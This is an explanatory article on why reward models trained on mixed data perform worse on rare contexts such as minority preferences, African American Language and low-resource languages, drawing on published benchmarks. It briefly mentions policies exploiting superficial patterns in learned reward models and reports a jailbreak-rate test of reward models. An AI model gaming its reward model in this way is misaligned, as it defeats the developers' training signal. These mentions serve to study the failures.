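# Neglect of rare contexts in multi-task reward learning and how to guard against it

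## What does it mean for a reward model to neglect a rare context?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries something and receives a score for how well it did, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In chess, the rules determine the score. No rule can score the responses to most requests people make of a language model, such as a letter of condolence or a summary of a contract, so developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score them. The reward model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same request, in which a person or an AI judge has marked the better one.

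A single reward model normally has to handle many kinds of request. Its training pairs may come from programming and casual chat, from a dozen languages, and from users with different tastes. Each such task, domain, language, user group or environment is a *context*. The *task mixture* is the combined training data from all contexts, including the share each one has. Training usually minimises the average error over this mixture, so a context with 2% of the data carries only 2% of the weight. A reward model can therefore look accurate overall while ranking responses in the rare context no better than chance.

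### From judgements to scores

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward model is usually built by adding a small layer to an existing language model. The layer converts the model's internal representation of a prompt x and response y into one number, the score r(x, y). The response that the judge preferred is y⁺, and the one the judge rejected is y⁻.

To learn from comparisons, the model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The standard rule comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. It gives every item a positive strength p, and a judge picks item i over item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Replacing each strength by e raised to the item's score, and dividing top and bottom by the first term, turns this into σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the scores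 that make the recorded judgements most probable. That is equivalent to minimising, on average over all pairs, the *Bradley–Terry loss*:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss falls as the model scores the preferred response further above the rejected one, so training pushes the first score up relative to the second. The *margin* is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at a margin of 0, and 2.13 at a margin of −2, where the model has the order backwards. Only differences between scores matter because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

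Researchers mostly test a reward model by counting how many pairs of responses it ranks correctly. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the fraction of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring therefore gets about 50%.

Developers use the scores in two ways. During training, the language model being trained (the *policy*) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. When answering a request, the policy can also write several candidate answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection). Errors in the scores affect both uses. If the scores are noise, best-of-N selection effectively picks a candidate at random, and if the ranking is reversed,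 it returns the worst one.

### Value functions

A *value function*, or critic, makes a forecast instead of a judgement: from a given situation, how much reward will the policy collect from here on? For a language model the situation s is the prompt plus the text so far, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the critic as an estimate of

V(s) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

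where rₜ is the reward at step t, E denotes the expected value under the current policy, and γ is a discount on later rewards. If a reward model scores only the finished response and γ is 1, the sum collapses to the score that the response will probably receive when it is complete. The critic has to keep learning as the policy changes, because its forecast concerns the current policy. The reward model normally stays fixed during this phase.

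In training, the critic's forecast serves as a baseline. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.6 and the response earns 0.9, the difference of 0.3 is the *advantage*, and because it is positive, the algorithm reinforces the response. If the response had earned 0.4, the algorithm would have suppressed it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that using a critic roughly doubles the memory required, since the critic is usually about as large as the policy, and warns that a drifting critic corrupts the updates without any obvious sign. Partly for these reasons, language-model training has moved towards methods without a critic, as *Le Critique* (2026) recounts. The best known is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Because this baseline is calculated from responses to the current prompt, it cannot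 be poorly fitted to a rare context in the way a learned critic can, although the reward model that scores the responses still can be.

Critics are still useful for choosing among actions. The Go program AlphaGo used one to guide its search through possible moves. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same idea for language models. At each step the policy proposes several actions, a critic Q(s, a) estimates the future reward after each action a, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate. In robotics, *SeeQ* (2026) reports a single critic for many manipulation tasks. Using this critic to select among candidate actions improved existing robot policies on four real-world two-armed tasks across two robot platforms. Such a critic is also trained on a mixture of tasks, so the question of whether it neglects rare contexts applies to it as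 much as to a reward model.

### Reward models beside verifiers and AI judges

Besides learned reward models, rewards can now come from programs that check whether code passes its tests or a sum is right, and from language models acting as judges. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a system that combines all three sources for general tasks such as writing, translation and role-play. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Learned reward models give steady scores with little computation, but policies can more easily exploit their superficial patterns. AI judges are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more from one reading to the next.

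For tasks without a checkable answer, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports an AI judge that compares each response with a fixed reference. The judge is trained on preference pairs with a loss similar to the one above, so it has its own task mixture. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces conventional scalar reward models with the policy itself, which judges responses against written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging along with its writing. The scalar reward model is thus one component among several, and its errors matter most in contexts where no program can check the answer.

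### What the average hides

The public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how uneven a mixture can be. It contains 40,476 human comparisons: 46.0% general requests, 21.9% code, 19.9% multilingual and 12.2% science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual part and Indonesian 2.1%, which is about 170 examples, or 0.4% of the whole dataset. The language shares roughly match those in the user conversations that supplied the prompts. Developers can choose the shares, however. For reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, *GLM-5* keeps mathematics, science, code and tool use roughly balanced and reports steady gains in all four.

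Suppose a mixture has k groups, where a *group* is a set of examples that counts as one context. Let group g have share p_g and mean loss L_g. Two objectives are then possible:

| Objective | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Average | p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₖLₖ |
| Worst-group | the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ |

The default is the average objective, known as empirical risk minimisation, which weights each group's loss by its share of the data. The worst-group objective ignores these shares, so a group with 2% of the data determines the objective if its loss is the highest, just as a group with 98% would. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the best-known method for training on the worst-group objective. The same idea can be applied one stage later, to the policy instead of the reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) study MaxMin-RLHF, which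 fits one reward model per group of annotators and then looks for the policy that maximises the lowest group reward, minus a penalty for straying from the original language model.

A reward model can have high average accuracy while doing no better than chance on a rare context. Suppose a common context makes up 98% of the mixture and a rare one 2%, and the model is 90% accurate on the common context and 50% accurate, or at chance, on the rare one. Its average accuracy is 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 50 = 89.2%.

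| | Common (98%) | Rare (2%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 50% | 89.2% | 50% |
| Rare context repaired | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Common context slightly better | 90.8% | 50% | 90.0% | 50% |

Raising accuracy in the rare context from chance to the level of the common context adds 0.8 points to average accuracy. A team could gain the same 0.8 points by slightly improving the common context and leaving the rare one at chance. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, the sampling error of the average is about one point, so the team might not notice either change. Measuring accuracy separately for each context distinguishes the two outcomes, provided that someone has labelled the contexts and collected enough test pairs from the rare one.

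### Rare, hard and conflicting contexts

A low score in one row of a table can have at least three causes, which call for different remedies. The score alone does not show which cause is responsible. The worst-group objective does not distinguish between them either, since it responds to the highest loss regardless of cause.

A reward model may neglect a rare context simply because it has *too few examples* of it. Mukherjee and colleagues reran an experiment on film reviews in which a majority of simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. MaxMin-RLHF gives each group its own reward model, so the majority's data could not distort the minority's scores. The minority still got worse responses as its share of the data shrank, and its results fell well short of those from a policy with access to the true rewards. It needed a share of about 20% before its results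 came near parity. In theory, too, a smaller group gets a weaker guarantee. If the reward is linear, then apart from a fixed term, the bound on the error of a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of its number of examples, so a group with a hundredth of the data has a bound ten times as wide.

*Difficulty* can lower a score even when data is not scarce. RM-Bench tests reward models on chat, safety, mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues report that, before they released their data, the best model on it reached 70.1% overall and only 56.1% on the subset labelled Hard. That is close to the 50% in the worked example, but the label describes the test pairs, not how many similar pairs the model had in training. A Hard label also doesn't prove that the shortfall is permanent. With the new data, Wang and colleagues' best conventional reward model reached 82.4% overall, so better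 data removed part of what had looked like difficulty.

With *conflicting preferences*, the labels themselves cause the neglect. If 98% of users prefer answer A to answer B, 2% prefer B, and the model's input doesn't show which kind of user is asking, the average Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.98 / 0.02), about 3.9, in favour of A. The model then ranks the pair correctly for every majority user and wrongly for every minority user, and ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change that optimum. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from DSP, a benchmark of preference styles. A reward model with the plain Bradley–Terry loss ranked 78.8% of pairs correctly for majority styles and 31.5% for minority styles. The overall figure of 71.7% implies that minority styles made up roughly 15% of the test. A model that had only learned too little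 about the minority would score near 50%, so a score this far below chance indicates that the model applied the majority's preferences to people who held the opposite ones.

*Distributional Preference Learning* and similar work trace such failures to missing inputs.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses *hidden context* to mean information that annotators relied on but the reward model never received. If the input identifies the user, the majority's and minority's preferences no longer contradict each other, and the model has to learn the minority's from few examples.

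### Neglect as a removable shortfall

*Neglect* is the part of a context's shortfall that more data from that context, or better weighting of the data, would remove. The natural measure is *excess loss*, a group's loss minus the lowest loss achievable on that group. A context can be rare without being neglected if what the model learns elsewhere carries over to it. It can also have a high loss with little neglect if the task is close to the limit of what the model can do or if annotators disagree. When groups of users have conflicting preferences and the model can't tell which group a user belongs to, extra weight on the minority moves error from one group to the other without eliminating it.

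Real contexts often mix these conditions. HelpSteer3-Preference has few Indonesian examples, and its annotators agreed somewhat less on the multilingual part (0.857, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the other parts (0.894 to 0.897). A low score on Indonesian could therefore reflect scarce data, noisier labels or both, and distinguishing these causes would require changing the training data.

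Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) made such a change in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They trained a small reward model on 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and measured its loss on separate STEM questions. They then used 6,796 STEM comparisons to learn a weight for each training example, and trained again on the same pool with those weights. The STEM loss fell by 15%, to 0.578. The starting loss must therefore have been about 0.68, barely below the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score. The 15% counts as neglect by the definition above, because the model and the pool of examples stayed the same. Rarity may not have been the only cause, because the learned weights can also reduce the influence of careless or misleading judgements, which do harm in common contexts too.

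## Do reward models do worse on contexts they rarely saw in training?

Driss and colleagues tested for neglect by changing the weights in training. Most published evidence is less direct and comes from comparing the accuracy of finished reward models across several contexts. A low score in a supposedly rare context is then only as informative as the estimate of that context's share of the training data. Researchers who simulate users can set these shares themselves, those who study dialects can estimate them from public datasets, and those who compare languages mostly infer them from the amount of text in each language on the web.

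### Users with uncommon preferences

A *personalised* reward model receives information about the user as well as the prompt and response. Zhao and colleagues tested three existing ways to build one. VPL (Variational Preference Learning) infers a hidden description of each user, GPO (Group Preference Optimization) learns such descriptions by training on many users so that it can adapt to new ones, and P-RLHF adds a learned code for each user to the model's input.

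The first dataset, Personal-LLM, has 100 simulated users. Ten reward models score eight responses to each prompt, and each simulated user is a set of weights on those ten scores. The response with the highest weighted score is treated as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. Each user has 20 of these pairs for training and 20 for testing. To measure how widely a user's taste is shared, Zhao and colleagues check whether the weights of each of the other 99 users give the same ranking on each of the user's 20 pairs. The *support rate* is the fraction of checks that agree, and the 15% of users with the lowest rates form the minority.

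The second dataset, DSP, has 500 simulated users, each with one of five preferred styles. Of these users, 60% prefer academic style, 25% prefer business style, and 5% prefer each of the other three, which count as minorities. A user's support rate here is the share of users who prefer the same style.

| Accuracy (%) | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
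|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |

The minority did worse with every method on both datasets. VPL and GPO did worse on the Personal-LLM minority than the plain model, so access to information about the user was not enough. P-RLHF helped a great deal but still left gaps of 19 and 9 points. In a linear fit to the Personal-LLM results, accuracy falls by about 7.7 points for every 10-point drop in support rate with the plain model, and by 5.2 points with P-RLHF.

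It is less clear that rarity caused these gaps. In Personal-LLM, the setting that controls the random weights is so extreme that nearly every simulated user's preferences come from just one of the ten reward models, picked at random. Each reward model therefore represents roughly ten of the 100 users. The minority users stand out mainly because their reward model ranks responses differently from the others, so the support rate on this dataset measures conflict between preferences more than how common each preference is.

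In DSP the training shares are known and differ by a factor of up to 12, but users' preferences also conflict, because each pair sets the user's own style against one of the other four, picked at random. For a minority user, a model that ignored the user and ranked styles by popularity would get every comparison with the academic and business styles wrong. Those make up half of the comparisons, and it would have to guess on the rest, so its accuracy would be 25%. The plain model, VPL and GPO scored not far above that, between 31% and 34%.

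Difficulty is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy on minority preferences. When Zhao and colleagues trained the P-RLHF model further on minority pairs alone, its accuracy on the DSP minority rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, higher than the majority's original 78.4%. The model could learn the minority's preferences from the data it already had, so much of the shortfall was neglect in the sense defined earlier. The extra training lowered the majority's accuracy to 49.4%, a loss that Zhao and colleagues designed their method, PAFO, to avoid.

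### A dialect that preference data seldom contain

Nobody sets how much of the training data comes from each real speech community. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that Black people speak in the United States and Canada. They started from RewardBench, a widely used English test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. They removed the items that contained code and translated the prompts and both responses of the remaining 1,843 into the dialect, using published rules for grammar and pronunciation.

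All 17 models were less accurate on the translated items. The drops ranged from 1 to 7 points and averaged 4, and 12 of the 17 were statistically significant. Some of the errors would matter in use. For example, when a prompt asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal above the answer "1234", but it scored "1234" higher when the prompt and responses were in the dialect.

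Mire and colleagues estimated how rare the dialect was in training by using an existing classifier that scores how closely a text resembles African American Language. They ran it on up to 30,000 examples from each public preference dataset used to train the models. For the 13 of 17 models with public data, average scores lay between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for naturally occurring texts in the dialect. The dialect therefore seems to be scarce in preference data. However, this estimate was made after training, and the 13 scores are too close together to show whether models that saw more of the dialect had smaller drops.

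The same classifier's scores also cast some doubt on the test items. The translated responses scored only 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the originals, so by this measure they are still much closer to mainstream English than to the dialect as people write it. Speakers of the dialect rated the output of the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. Spellings like those in "known to deh owner of deh device", from one translated refusal, may lower a model's accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the dialect.

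A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Mire and colleagues compared the scores each model gave to matching texts in the two varieties. On the machine-translated responses, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, by a wide margin. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts came largely from social media and had no prompts, so they were unusual inputs for a reward model, and the experiment measured score levels rather than accuracy. Still, the uniform result did not hold for human-written text, so the 4-point drop is good evidence that reward models handle these translated items worse but weaker evidence about how they handle the dialect itself.

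### Languages with less data

The largest comparisons are between languages. In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, had people check the results, and removed items that translated badly. All 25 models they tested did worse on average in these languages than in English. Language models prompted to act as judges lost 3 points on average. Models trained on preferences, either with a separate scoring layer or by adjusting the policy directly on preference pairs, lost more than 8, and the worst lost more than 13.

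Accuracy also tended to rise with the amount of data available in a language. Averaged over all models, it was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%). Gureja and colleagues grouped the languages by a general classification of how many resources each one has, which is a poor guide to a language's share of a given model's preference data, so training frequency is only presumed here. How much accuracy fell in a given language also varied greatly between models. Tülu 2 13B, an open model, scored 73.6% in German and 57.5% in Persian, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.5% and 81.9%.

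Poor translation could also explain lower accuracy in other languages, since it can damage only the non-English items. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points, which is as large as the average gap for the prompted judges. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect for models that judge answers to questions about images. The study tested 22 such models in 25 languages, including Kazakh, for which data is scarce. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 68.8% across languages with the study's best translator and 58.1% with its weakest.

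Laskar and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages reflect real behaviour of the judges, because the ranking of the models stayed the same under all three translators. A stable ranking doesn't prove this, since poor Kazakh translations could lower every model's score without changing the order. More persuasively, GPT-5 scored 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh, so the Kazakh items must have kept nearly all the information needed to answer them. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 69.6% to 62.0% on the same items. A strong model may be less affected by clumsy wording, but damaged labels can't account for most of that 7.6-point gap.

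Two further problems complicate these figures. First, Laskar and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if they could not extract a verdict from it, so a model that fails to follow the output format in Kazakh appears to judge badly in Kazakh. Some models scored well below 50% overall, which suggests that this happened often. Second, most of the models are general-purpose systems whose developers have not published their training mixtures. The one model in the study with specialised training as a judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, scored close to chance in both English (50.1%) and Kazakh (52.5%), so its results would show no gap however uneven its training data was.

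Label errors could also contribute a few points. Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to judge a sample of the translated pairs without seeing the original labels. After corrections, the speakers agreed with the labels on 98.0% of the Spanish pairs, 95.3% of the Indonesian and 94.2% of the Hindi. If every remaining disagreement were due to a wrong label, even a perfect model would score about 4 points lower in Hindi than in Spanish.

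### When the items themselves differ

Translated tests hold the content fixed, but they leave out whatever is specific to a culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures. The prompts cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language use such as idioms. For each prompt, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

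When Zhang and colleagues grouped the languages by resources, the better-resourced ones had higher average accuracy and varied less from model to model. Individual models' scores didn't always follow this pattern. The best model overall, Qwen3-235B, scored 83.4% on the German items, 79.8% on the Thai and 71.5% on the English, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse in English than in any other language. English is very unlikely to be the rarest language in these models' training data, so the most likely explanation is that the items differ in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that the good and bad responses in the English items on language use often differed only subtly. A low score on one culture's items therefore can't establish neglect unless the items' difficulty is accounted for separately.

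Although M-RewardBench compares languages more cleanly, CARB seems to be the better guide to how well a reward model serves people from different cultures. Zhang and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models, then tested the resulting models on cultural tasks in many languages. A reward model's accuracy on CARB explained more than 60% of the variation in scores on these tasks, while its accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10%.

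### A bias that accuracy does not detect

All the results so far count correct rankings, but Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) compared the scores themselves in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. They gave four reward models and four prompted judges the same content in 23 languages and found that languages with less data received higher scores. Among the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, was −0.81. English received the lowest scores. The share of web pages is again a stand-in for training frequency, since the comparison did not include the models' actual training mixtures.

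A model can have this bias and still rank most pairs correctly. The Bradley–Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't tie the level of scores in one language to the level in another. The level matters when a developer applies one cut-off to all languages, as a safety filter might. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off at the median score and counted how many responses passed. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked 93% of safety pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of the English responses passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One response that accepted a loaded premise about free speech scored −4.51 in English and was filtered out, while its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

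The cause of the higher scores is not settled. Zhou and colleagues suspected that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain, and scores were indeed higher for text to which the underlying language model assigned lower probability. But the language of the text still predicted the score after they controlled for this. In practice, speakers of less common languages may get both a less accurate reward model and a laxer filter, and a standard accuracy test would detect only the lower accuracy.

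### Languages absent from reward training

If having little training data in a language were enough to cause a large gap, reward models should do very badly in languages with none. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) lets us check this by comparing two families of reward models built on the Qwen3 language models. The R3 models had reward training only in English, while the MR3 models had it in 72 languages. Both families write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows how many points higher each model scored on the English RewardBench than on the 23 languages of M-RewardBench.

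| Starting model | Before reward training | After English only (R3) | After 72 languages (MR3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The R3 models had no reward training in any of the 23 languages, yet their accuracy was within 3 points of their English accuracy. This is probably because the starting models had already learned these languages from ordinary text, so reward training in English only had to teach what makes one response better than another, and most of that carries over. A context's share of the preference data is therefore a poor measure of how much relevant data a reward model has learned from, because the model also draws on its earlier training.

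The mixture still made some difference. For the 14-billion-parameter model, English-only training raised accuracy by 1.3 points in English and lowered it by 0.4 points in the other languages. Training in 72 languages raised accuracy by 1.1 points in English and 0.7 points in the other languages. This is close to an experiment on the mixture, but the amount of data also changed. The R3 models were trained on 4,000 or 14,000 examples and the MR3 models on 100,000.

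Nemotron-49B has an English version, trained on about 22,400 examples, and a multilingual version, trained on about 40,500 examples in 13 languages. The multilingual version scored 0.8 points higher on the 23 languages and 0.9 points higher in English, even though English made up a smaller share of its data. On a separate Indonesian test, it scored 1.2 points lower. If smaller shares caused the errors, scores should have fallen in English and risen in the other languages. The larger amount of data seems to have mattered more than how it was divided among languages.

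These results also suggest that the language gap has narrowed since Gureja and colleagues measured it, at least for models that generate a written judgement. The best MR3 model scored 90.8% in English and 89.2% across the 23 languages. Of the 23 models that Anugraha and colleagues compared, 21 did better in English, mostly by less than 4 points. One of the two exceptions, Prometheus-8x7B, had reward training only in English. The improvement is less certain for models that output only a score, since Skywork-LLaMA-8B's English and Ukrainian scores differ by 6 points.

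The narrowing may also not extend to the languages with the least data. Laskar and colleagues added Kazakh to their study because they considered none of the languages in M-RewardBench to be low-resource, and most of their models did worst on it. More encouragingly, when Anugraha and colleagues asked 20 native speakers of 12 languages to rate the models' written reasoning, the speakers often preferred MR3's, even in very low-resource languages absent from its reward training. However, the ratings did not measure whether the models' verdicts were correct.

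### Is the pattern systematic?

Reward models do worse on rarer contexts fairly consistently. All 17 models did worse on the translated dialect items, all 25 did worse outside English on M-RewardBench, and every method that Zhao and colleagues tested did worse on the minority. Many of the models share the same starting language models and preference data, and several of the tests share the same RewardBench items, so these results are not independent. But chance alone would not produce such a consistent result.

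Showing that accuracy depends on a context's share of the training data requires an experiment that changes that share while keeping the total amount of data, the other contexts and the test items the same. None of the comparisons of dialects, languages and cultures does this. Zhao and colleagues tried minority groups of 10%, 15% and 20%, but this moved the line between minority and majority users and left the training data unchanged. The film-review experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues did vary the minority's share, but it measured the policy's responses, and its simulated annotators had opposing tastes, so it can't show how much rarity matters when tastes don't conflict.

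The size of the gap does not closely follow a group's share of the training data. In DSP, styles with 5% of the users each scored 47 points below the majority under the plain model. In the R3 models, languages with no reward training scored only 3 points below English. The two cases differ in how much the model could learn from other data. It learns Persian or Hindi in earlier training, and a good argument in English usually remains good in translation. But no other data can show that a particular user prefers a poetic answer, and the majority's data favors other styles. In these simulations, the disadvantage of users whose uncommon preferences conflict with the majority's can therefore fairly be called systematic. For languages and dialects, the evidence supports a frequent but mostly modest disadvantage, and rarity in the reward data is only one possible cause.

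## Why does training on the average leave rare contexts behind?

A rare context can fall behind for at least five reasons. Its errors barely affect the average loss, it supplies too few examples, its users' preferences conflict with common ones in ways the model can't detect, other contexts compete with it inside the model, or the model wrongly applies to it what it learned from them. Several of these causes often operate at once, but they respond differently to changes in training, so researchers can use experiments to tell them apart.

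### Errors that barely affect the average

Suppose the loss on each example is between 0 and 1. Failing completely on a context that makes up a share α of the examples then adds at most α to the average loss. In practice, training stops when the average loss is within some ε of the optimum. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop with a model that fails throughout the rare context and is perfect everywhere else.

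*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic in a theorem about reinforcement learning agents that pursue the wrong goal. The theorem shows that training can end with such an agent, but not how likely that is. The Bradley–Terry loss has no upper limit, so a confidently wrong reward model can have a loss above 1 per pair. But a model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of only 0.69 per pair, which adds just 0.014 to the average loss if the context makes up 2% of the data.

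Training also tends to reach rare examples last. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a simplified model in which each class has its own parameter. Plain gradient descent on the average loss scales each class's gradient by the class's share of the data, π, so each step multiplies its remaining error by 1 − ηπ, where η is the step size. With η = 1, a class with 98% of the data has 2% of its error left after one step. A class with 2% of the data needs 194 steps to get that far, and a much larger step size would make training on the common class unstable.

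Kunstner and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier. Half of its training data came from ten handwritten digits with about 5,000 images each, and the other half from about 10,000 artificial classes with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the small classes, while Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, progressed on both halves. Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, which cancels π in the simplified model. Slow learning is therefore probably a smaller problem for reward models than the arithmetic implies. But π cancels completely only if a rare context has its own parameters, and contexts in a reward model share most of their parameters.

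The Bradley–Terry loss also shifts training toward rare pairs once the model ranks the common ones confidently. Its slope with respect to the margin has size 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, so confidently ranked pairs have little further effect on the model. If the rare pairs in the earlier 98% and 2% mixture are stuck at a margin of 0, they contribute 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the average slope. The common pairs contribute less than that once their margins pass about 4.6, and from then on the rare pairs dominate, other things being equal. Given enough capacity and time, training on the average therefore returns to the rare context, and a large model can end with almost no training loss in any group.

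This correction is weaker for pairs whose responses the model represents similarly. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the size of an update depends on 1 − σ(margin) and on the distance between the model's representations of the two responses. In the final scoring layer, it is exactly the product of the two. Two programs that differ by one logical error have similar representations, so the pair produces only a small update even if the model ranks it wrongly. Of the four categories in RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the closest representations and produced the smallest updates.

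When Xie and colleagues rescaled each pair's loss to offset this distance, reasoning accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points in four experiments, and average accuracy by 1 to 2 points. They did not vary how common reasoning pairs were in training, so the effect is separate from rarity. Both effects would hurt accuracy in a rare context made up of subtle comparisons.

If the model neglects a rare context because it contributes little to the average loss, the loss on that context's *training* pairs will still be high when training stops. Training for more steps or giving the context a larger weight should then lower that loss without new data.

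### Too few examples

A model can also fit every rare pair it has and still misjudge new ones. The square-root bound that Mukherjee and colleagues use for a group's own linear reward model scales roughly as √(d/N), where d is the number of features and N is the number of pairs. It is about seven times as large with 200 pairs as with 10,000. The bound limits the error only for combinations of features that the pairs cover. A large language model's final layer has thousands of features, so 200 pairs leave most combinations untested.

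Most reward models pool data from all contexts, so examples from elsewhere help too. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) approximate a group's error as the sum of three terms:

a·n_g^(−p) + b·n^(−q) + c

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the number from all groups, and c is a floor that more data cannot lower. The other letters are constants that depend on the task and the group. As an illustration, Rolf and colleagues use a linear model in which two groups share all their weights but differ by a constant. Only a group's own examples reveal its constant, which adds an error proportional to 1/n_g. Examples from both groups help to estimate the d shared weights, which add an error of order d/n. With 200 examples from the group, 10,000 in total and 1,000 shared weights, these errors are about 0.005 and 0.1 times the noise variance. Having few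 examples adds very little to this group's error because nearly everything the model must learn about it is common to both groups.

Real tasks fall at different points between these extremes. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. For classifying images of animals and vehicles, each group's accuracy depended almost entirely on the number of examples from that group. For predicting ratings from book reviews, the total number of examples mattered more. The fitted exponents imply that fifty times as many examples from the group would divide the first term by about 6 for animal images, but by only 1.3 for reviews of history books. They caution that a range of parameters fits the data about equally well. None of the five tasks involved preferences between responses.

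When a context has too few training pairs, the model's loss is low on those pairs but high on unseen pairs from the same context. Giving the training pairs more weight does little, because the model already fits them.

### Conflicts that the model cannot see

When annotators disagree and the model can't tell them apart, the fitted margin follows from their shares, as in the earlier example of a 98% majority. If 90% prefer answer A, 10% prefer answer B, and m is the margin in favour of A, the average loss is

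−0.9 log σ(m) − 0.1 log σ(−m)

The average loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.9, which gives m = ln 9, or about 2.2. The loss is then 0.11 on the majority's pairs and 2.30 on the minority's. The model ranks all of the minority's pairs wrongly, however much data it has.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating another. This score reflects how many people prefer a response but not how much the choice matters to them.

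The paper gives the example of a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant less likely to mention it. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but low-income students may miss the information that would have made college affordable. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone. The work that introduced MaxMin-RLHF contains a related impossibility result for single reward models.

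A hidden conflict between standards does damage even when neither standard is rare. *Distributional Preference Learning* reports an experiment on a dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model was not given the standard used for each pair. It was then tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

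| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness pairs | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had twice as much data as either of the others, yet on each measure it did worse than the model trained for that purpose. If a shortage of data were the cause, the combined model would have done better.

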